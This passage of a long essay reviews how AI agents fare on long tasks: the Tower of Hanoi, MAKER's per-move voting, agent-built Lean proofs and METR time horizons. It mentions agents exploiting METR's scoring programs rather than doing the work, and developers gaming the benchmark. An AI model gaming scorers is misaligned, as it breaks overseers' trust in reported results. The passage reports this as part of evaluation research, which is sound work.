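In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test models that think before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They asked the models to list every move and checked the lists with a simulator. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but nearly all its attempts with eight or more were wrong. Around the point where their accuracy fell to zero, the models also began to write fewer thinking tokens, although most were well below their token limits.

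The researchers then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because working out a solution should take much more computation than following one. It is less surprising if the models' main problem was execution, as in the running-sum test. Some critics suggested that the models had already memorised the Hanoi algorithm, so the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle about swapping checkers, and supplying the algorithm didn't help there either.

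### Which objections hold

The best-known reply is Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. It argues that the experiment did not separate reasoning from the ability to type out a long answer, included puzzles with no solution, and wrongly used solution length as a measure of difficulty.

The point about long answers holds for the largest puzzles. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens. The prompt also told models to write out the complete list whenever they considered a solution in their thinking, so a model would need to write it at least twice, using about 82,000 tokens when the limit was 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper, but by this estimate even 12 was too many. With eight disks, though, two lists take only about 5,000 tokens,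 and the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, when the models still had plenty of tokens left.

The objection about impossible puzzles is also correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too, but the models had mostly failed by three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

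That result supports Lawsen's point about length. Claude could list 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that Claude saw fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

Lawsen also recommends accepting other forms of answer, including a program that prints the moves. A few lines of code can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such a program would not show whether a model can carry out the steps, just as using software in an integration exam would not show whether a student can integrate. A program is the better choice for anyone who needs the moves. But agents also face long tasks that no short program can do, and for those it matters how well they carry out the steps themselves.

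Claude's results don't quite fit a constant error rate, although the table shows that a constant 1% rate would produce a steep fall in success between five and eight disks, with no sudden loss of ability. If Claude solved 95% of the five-disk puzzles, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 66% of those with eight. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after move 100 with 10. So its error rate must have risen as the puzzle grew.

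The experiment is therefore good evidence that early-2025 models had trouble carrying out a known procedure in one long answer, but much weaker evidence about reasoning in general. The task length at which models fail has probably increased since then. GPT-5, released two months later, could add up more than 2,000 numbers in one reply.

### One move per call

If long answers cause the trouble, one remedy is to ask for short ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that uses a separate model call for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the last move. The model replies with the next move and the new position, and the software copies both into the next prompt.

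The strategy needs no history beyond the last move. With an even number of disks, for example, a player can alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg (going from the third peg back to the first) and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The player can tell from the last move which of the two comes next. Models usually suggest the strategy in MAKER's prompt without being given it, which may help explain why supplying an algorithm made so little difference in the Apple experiment.

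No call includes the earlier moves, so the millionth prompt is no longer than the first, and past mistakes can't make the model more likely to err again. When Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate per move stayed about the same across the models they tested. This suggests that in the Apple experiment, the length of the answer hurt accuracy more than the number of disks did.

Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes about a million moves, so even one mistake in 1,000 moves would mean about 1,000 mistakes. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each move and accepts one only when it has $k$ more votes than any other.

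To see how much this helps, suppose that a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead, then change every right vote to a wrong one and every wrong vote to a right one. The new series ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also holds for the total chances of a right and a wrong decision:

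$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k, \qquad P(\text{wrong}) \approx \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$$

The approximation works when $p$ is close to 1. With 99% step accuracy and 20 disks, the results are:

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of a wrong step | Wrong steps expected | Chance that every step is right | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 | 1 |
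| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising $k$ from 3 to 4 takes about a third more calls and turns a likely failure into a near-certain success. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Keeping the cost low requires small steps. According to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much if each call had to produce 1,000 moves, because entirely correct answers would be so rare that the required lead would be hard to reach.

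For the full run they chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't think before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes but would have cost more overall. With 20 disks and $k = 3$, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. (GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than the 99% in the table, so a lead of three was enough.)

### What voting assumes

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so a model that gets a step wrong once will probably get it right the next time. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

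One such step can ruin a run of a million steps, because voting lowers accuracy when the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers that to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%.

MAKER reduces the risk by discarding any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Repairing badly formatted replies instead of discarding them led to more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Voting had hardly helped Gemma 3 with its running total, possibly because every vote was based on the same long history.

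The Tower of Hanoi also suits this method in ways that most work doesn't. People supplied the strategy, so the system never had to find out what the steps were. The position of 20 disks fits on a line or two, and only the last move matters from what happened earlier. Each step has one right answer, so the software can count votes by looking for identical replies.

Booking a trip has none of these advantages. The agent can't safely pass on just the current bookings, for the same reason that compaction is risky. And if two calls return different hotels, the software would count them as disagreeing, even if both hotels are good.

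Meyerson and colleagues have begun to address the first problem with a version in which models also propose and vote on ways to divide a task. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

### A proof checker instead of a vote

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is valid, which is better than a vote. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check them. A small part of Lean's code, the kernel, checks that every step follows from basic logical axioms (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

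With a reliable checker, a model needs to succeed only once. If each attempt at a proof has a chance $p$ of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds only 5% of the time would have a 99% chance of finding a proof within 90 attempts. At that success rate, a vote between the right answer and one common wrong answer would almost always select the wrong answer.

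The checker itself has to be correct. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that made a false, very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem look valid. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, and checking a proof with more than one of them makes a bug much less likely to go unnoticed.

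### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that rely on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Mathematicians expected that translating the proof into Lean would take years. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean version that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days in August. It contains about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, plus hundreds of thousands of smaller lemmas.

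The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic succeeded after moving the work to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

Each card, the platform's unit of work, is a theorem statement, along with its proof once the platform has accepted one. To prove a card, an agent may propose simpler statements that would together imply it, and these become new cards below it in a tree. Every agent could see in the tree which cards were still open and which others depended on them, and plain-language descriptions of the theorems helped agents find results they could reuse. The platform therefore stored the project's state outside any agent's context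 window. The agents wrote about six billion tokens in total, far more than any window holds, but only about 200,000 per theorem.

An agent that uses a theorem needs its exact statement but not its proof. Agents could therefore work on different levels of the tree at the same time, and an agent could finish a proof that relied on a statement not yet proved.

This made mistakes in the statements serious. Lean can reject a bad proof, but a rejection doesn't show whether the statement itself is false. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before work on it began. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, describes several errors that agents caught. On the ninth day, an agent found that a statement was false. The agents corrected it, and less than three hours later they had proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the last day, one agent approved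 a false lemma after arguing that a certain case worked. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent had tried to write a proof.

Agents also misjudged how hard the work was. One estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that it depended on a theorem they expected to take months. They estimated that a different step would take weeks, but it took just over two hours because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

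People wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. During the run they mostly suggested priorities, such as finishing one important theorem soon. But they had also chosen the goal and replaced the system in which the agents first failed. The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument, so they didn't have to invent the main stages, but they had to write the thousands of smaller statements that filled the gaps. Dividing a task this way is much harder than dividing it as MAKER does.

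When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent told the team that this wasn't yet a full check. Prove2Me had checked each card separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were true, so two theorems that relied on each other could both pass without either being proved. Anthropic therefore recompiled all the cards, confirmed that there was no such circular reasoning and built the whole proof as a single project. An independent version of Lean's kernel also accepted the proof. Another program confirmed that it proved the intended theorem, so a badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof can't have changed what the agents finally proved.

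Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a lot about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

### A proof with mistakes in it

A month later, the company Axiom Math completed an even larger project, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries, and the classification is a complete list of them. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

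The work was divided into roughly 100 milestones and 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article also reports that the system found 34 major logical discrepancies in the published arguments. For example, a 1986 proof of a key theorem relied on a claim that fails for a particular group. To repair the proof, the system and the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon proved a new theorem, using ideas that Solomon had published in 1976.

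So even a plan that experts had relied on for decades contained steps that didn't work as written. MAKER could not have discovered this, because it uses voting only to decide how to carry out the strategy and never checks the strategy itself. The Lean proof couldn't be completed until someone fixed the gap.

Both projects had a published proof to follow, but large teams of agents have also worked without one. Quanta Magazine reported that in September 2026, 10,000 OpenAI agents settled a famous open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that Lean confirmed the result.

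### When the parts depend on each other

The failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem show that a good checker isn't enough. The agents in those attempts could use Lean too, which can confirm that a piece of work is correct but not that anyone needs it. They had no reliable shared record of what others had done and what remained.

A shared record helps most when the parts are easy to separate. Suppose three agents each plan one city of the trip. They could agree on 4 to 7 June for Berlin, with a budget of 500 euros, and the Berlin agent could then work alone, as if it had a theorem to prove. But if the cheapest suitable hotel costs 540 euros, another agent has to save 40 euros, which might mean changing its dates and therefore the trains. The main difficulty is now setting the dates and budgets rather than planning each city, and no agent can set them well without knowing what the others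 will find.

Dividing a long problem into parts can make a model perform worse, as it did when GPT-5.2 worked on long mathematics problems as a recursive model. When the model was given hints about how to divide the problems, it did better than when it hadn't divided them at all, so its own way of dividing them caused at least part of the loss.

Teams of agents can manage some dependence between tasks if they are free to adjust. Axiom later translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related subjects, into 16 million lines of Lean. The definitions in the reference work build on each other so closely that the company wasn't sure the translation would work. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the staff imposed only a loose hierarchy and let the agents find tasks they could do in parallel. Lean could still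 reject any proof that didn't fit the definitions it used.

Without such a checker, a team has to rely on its members to notice mistakes and act on them, which the agents in the failed team runs described earlier mostly didn't do. Reviews between agents worked much better in the Fermat project, though one review still passed a false lemma. Lean provided a final safeguard, because an agent couldn't have completed a valid proof of a false lemma.

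Even in that project, the agents' work was weaker in the ways that Lean doesn't check. In an assessment in Anthropic's log, Claude notes that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, because agents proved each card in isolation. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The proof has almost no explanations for human readers, and many of its theorems cover only the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. It is also hard to maintain. Moving it to a newer version of Lean required individual repairs to 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files.

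## Software tasks of increasing length: how the success rate falls

Unlike a running total or a Tower of Hanoi solution, most software work doesn't have steps that researchers can count, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

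METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go. A set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 agents could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex program in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

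### Timing people, then running agents

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

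METR then runs an agent six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct their scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by $2^\beta$. With a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, an agent would complete about 75% of half-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks.

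### From one hour to 27

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the time almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. The best horizon was about an hour. It has grown quickly since:

| Date of the measurement | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | best model at the time | about 1 hour |
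| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The first and last rows alone would imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks.

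METR has changed its tasks twice because they were becoming too easy for the models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so the measured rate of progress depends partly on which tasks METR uses. In May 2026, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

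The individual figures are very uncertain. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of tasks matters a lot, even with older models. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao fitted curves using only tasks that each model had attempted at least twice. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2 hours 12 minutes on the older tasks and 4 hours 54 minutes on the revised ones.

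### How much reliability a 27-hour horizon implies

Few people would give an agent a job that it fails half the time. To find the longest task it can do more reliably than that, we need to know how its risk of failure changes with task length.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is the same for every minute of human work, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

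$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the compounding rule from the running-sum test, with minutes instead of steps. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours ($27 \times \log_2(1/0.8)$). For 99% success, the limit would be only 23 minutes.

Measured 80% horizons are often shorter than a constant hazard predicts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, while a constant hazard would predict 93. The model's success rate dropped on quite short tasks but was higher than expected on long ones, which indicates a falling hazard. In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton also found falling hazards when he fitted a more flexible curve to the data for leading models. Ord withdrew his proposal the following month, concluding that hazard rates decline as a task goes on.

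A falling hazard sounds like good news, and on very long tasks it is. But for a given 50% horizon, it makes the horizons at higher reliability worse, because more of the failures occur on short tasks. Here is what three different curves imply for an agent with a 27-hour horizon:

| Curve | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 5 minutes |
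| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 2.7 hours | 46 seconds |

The two slopes are realistic, since Zhao's fits for ten leading models on the revised tasks ranged from about 0.6 to 1.0. So two agents with the same 50% horizon could have 99% horizons that differ by a factor of seven, and a different type of curve makes the range much wider.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If an agent's true success rate is 99%, one broken task in a hundred roughly doubles its measured failure rate.

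Even the 80% figures depend heavily on the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on the easiest tasks. Such failures tend to flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves up to double the 80% horizon and lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. If both of the largest corrections applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its horizons would be 54 minutes and about 3 hours 8 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. The corrections may not both apply in full to this model, but they are large enough that the gap between its estimated 80% horizon of 27 minutes and the predicted 93 minutes is weak evidence against Ord's original idea.

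An 80% horizon can also mean either the task length at which a model's success rate averages 80% across all tasks of that length, or the length at which it completes a typical task in 80% of runs. According to Zhao, an analysis by Jonas Moss found that accounting for differences between tasks of the same length changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

### Why the curve can't show how agents fail

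Those differences between tasks cause a deeper problem. A curve can show a falling hazard even if the hazard never falls in any task.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 5% risk of failure for each hour of human work, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. Neither risk changes during a task. The agent then completes 72.5% of one-hour tasks, so its success rate falls by 27.5% over the first hour. It completes 43.9% of four-hour tasks and 40.3% of five-hour tasks, a relative fall of only about 8% over the fifth hour. The hazard seems to have fallen by more than two-thirds because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks once they are a few hours long, so most of its remaining successes are on easy ones.

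Demographers have known about this effect for decades, since frail people tend to die earlier and leave a hardier population behind. Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao worked out exactly what it means for METR's curves. Suppose that a task with difficulty $Z$ and length $t$ has a success rate of

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$$

where $s$ is a constant and $k$ describes how the hazard changes within the task. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Zhao proved that a logistic curve with slope $\beta$ can come from any value of $k$ that is at least $\beta$, given the right mixture of easy and hard tasks. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise. More tasks would give a more precise curve, but wouldn't settle which of these is right.

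### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help, because two runs of a task share its difficulty. If the runs are otherwise independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}$$

Succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. If the hazard is constant ($k = 1$), the longer task is twice as long. If the hazard rises ($k > 1$), it is less than twice as long, because its later minutes carry more risk.

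Take a curve with a slope of 0.8 and tasks exactly at the 50% horizon. The chance that both runs succeed is $1/(1 + 2^{0.8/k})$:

| Hazard within each task | $k$ | Length of the equivalent single task | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 50% | 33.3% |
| Constant | 1 | 2 times | 50% | 36.5% |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 times | 50% | 43.1% |

The three cases have identical single-run curves at every length and differ only in the last column. For comparison, both runs would succeed 25% of the time if every task at this length were equally hard, and 50% of the time if every task either always succeeded or always failed.

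A rising hazard makes two runs of the same task more likely to have the same outcome. When the hazard rises steeply, a small increase in length takes a task from nearly certain success to nearly certain failure. The average curve is much flatter than that, so the tasks must differ widely in how long they can get before the agent starts to fail. At any particular length, most tasks are therefore ones that the agent either nearly always completes or nearly always fails.

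### What METR's repeated runs suggest

When METR ran the same model on a task several times, every run had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, two runs would both succeed on about 42% of these tasks.

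Zhao cites another analysis, by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, that looked at four runs at a time. On average, the task length at which all four succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, where a single run succeeds half the time. If the hazard were constant, it would be four times shorter.

Zhao used the repeated runs to estimate $1/k$, which is below 1 when the hazard rises. The estimates for the five leading models on METR's original tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.43, and all five uncertainty intervals were entirely below 1. The estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. No model had an interval entirely above 1 on either set of tasks, so the data contain no clear sign of the falling hazard that Ord and Hamilton inferred from the curve.

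The evidence from the revised tasks is weaker. Only five leading models had enough runs from separate batches for the same comparison, and three of them had intervals below 1. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models had an interval below 1.

The conclusion also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Difficulty must vary in the same way among short and long tasks, and the logistic curve must be the right shape. METR must not have rerun tasks because of earlier results, and the runs must be independent once we allow for the task's difficulty. A server fault that affected several runs at once would make their results agree for reasons other than difficulty, so Zhao compared runs from separate batches. This removes the effect of faults limited to one batch, but not of faults that persist across batches.

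The hardest assumption to accept is that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for longer. METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, a $k$ above 1 could equally mean that agents become more error-prone as they work or that longer tasks are harder from the start, with their difficulty for an agent growing faster than the time they take a person.

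The agreement between runs matters to someone using an agent under either explanation. Even with a reliable test to check each attempt, retrying helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. GPT-5 failed all six attempts on a third of the tasks, so retrying did not help on those.

### Does length cause the failures?

In 2025, METR suggested that agents struggle more with stringing together many actions than with any single step. The running-sum test shows that length can cause failure by itself, since every step in it is equally easy. In METR's data, though, longer tasks may also contain harder steps. The time a person takes to complete a task doesn't measure how difficult its hardest step is.

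Nguyen and Fithian compared how long tasks take people with how hard they were for 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length made almost no difference to its difficulty. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. The lack of difference between 2 and 30 minutes is hard to explain if every minute of human work adds the same risk, because a 30-minute task would then carry 15 times the risk of a 2-minute one. These tasks may be similarly hard for agents because an agent can write a short program in one go, whether it would take a person 2 minutes or 30.

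Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier. A steady doubling of the horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean a steady improvement in ability.

These results and the strong agreement between runs suggest that longer tasks fail more often partly because they are harder. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to vary length while keeping the task the same, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals. For software, Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several points, running each version repeatedly and planting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

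### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR chose tasks that it could score fairly and automatically, which makes them tidier than most paid work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original paper listed several differences. None of the tasks involve working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The trip to Vienna, Prague and Berlin has all three features if several agents share the booking, because they have to agree on dates, stay within a budget and avoid paying for hotels that they can't cancel.

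METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. In later work, their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A program can pass its tests and still be badly organised or hard for colleagues to maintain, as with the Fermat proof and its hundreds of copies of the same lemma.

The November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him. The 27-hour horizon comes from tasks with answers that METR can check, so it doesn't cover this kind of work.

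### Other criticisms, and how well they hold up

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, argues that 50% is too low a standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he writes that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher levels. But a similar growth rate doesn't help someone who needs 99% reliability today, and the table above shows that the 50% horizon is of little use to them.

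However, the 80% horizon has grown a great deal. A chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows it rising from 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview a few months later, in early 2026. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed between the two measurements.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR says most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It acknowledges that its times are probably longer than someone who already knows the project would need, and compares its testers to new employees or freelancers. The tasks that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can handle may therefore take an experienced team member much less than a day.

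Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than average by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to its strongest testers, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

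Developers could also train for the test. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the range of task lengths that mattered most for leading models in late 2025 contained only 14 tasks, and METR had published descriptions of the tasks it draws on. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which AI companies have their own reasons to train on. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, which prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on similar problems. That training would make models better at such problems, though the improvement might not extend to other kinds of work.

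The November report doesn't fully remove this concern, but the growth from one hour to 27 hours is too large for any of these measurement errors to explain. It is much less certain whether that growth carries over to ordinary work. With a slope between 0.6 and 0.8, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete roughly 80% to 85% of three-hour tasks. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

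## Freelance projects and laboratory research: how much agents finish unaided

OpenAI's 46% is well below the 80% to 85% expected from a 27-hour horizon on tasks of about that length. The agents may be worse at real work, but the gap also depends on how OpenAI selected, timed and scored the tasks. Freelance projects give a clearer comparison because a professional has already done the same job.

### Paid projects, judged from a client's point of view

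*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work the professional delivered. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars, and some took more than 100 hours.

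An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work by itself. Three people then compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The assessors agreed 94% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything.

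In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 in total, out of about $144,000 for all 240, so they were cheaper than average. Across all the agents tested, the successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data work, such as making sound effects for a retro video game.

Newer models score much higher. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, roughly double the previous best of about 21%, which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached in September.

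The 41% figure applies only to the kinds of freelance work in the index, which leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job, so missing information, a common problem in ordinary work, can't explain many of the failures.

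### A house that changes between views

To see why the 2025 agents failed, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the assessors' comments from about 400 evaluations. Some of the agents' work had more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

In one project, an agent produced several 3D views of a house, but the house looked different from one view to the next. A client couldn't use the set even if every picture looked good by itself.

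Mazeika and colleagues found that inconsistencies were especially common when agents used AI generation tools. If an image generator makes each view of a building separately, it may put the windows in different places. An architect can avoid this by producing every view from one 3D model, so that moving a window in the model moves it in all the pictures.

Other failures have different causes. Some agents drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes, which suggests a lack of skill. One delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. It may have lost track of the required length, or it may have used a video generator that could make only short clips. The assessors saw only the finished files, so their comments can't show which explanation is right.

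The 14.8% is therefore only a rough guide to how often agents failed to keep the parts of a project consistent. Some of the incomplete work could have the same cause. But poor quality was about three times as common as inconsistency, so better memory alone wouldn't have fixed most of these projects.

Many agents also failed to notice their mistakes, particularly when they needed to look at the result or try it out, as with buildings and games. It is easy to write a program that checks that a video file opens and lasts eight minutes, but much harder to write one that checks whether two pictures show the same house.

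These figures describe agents from 2025. The mix of failures has probably changed now that the best model succeeds on two-fifths of the projects.

### Requests from researchers at OpenAI

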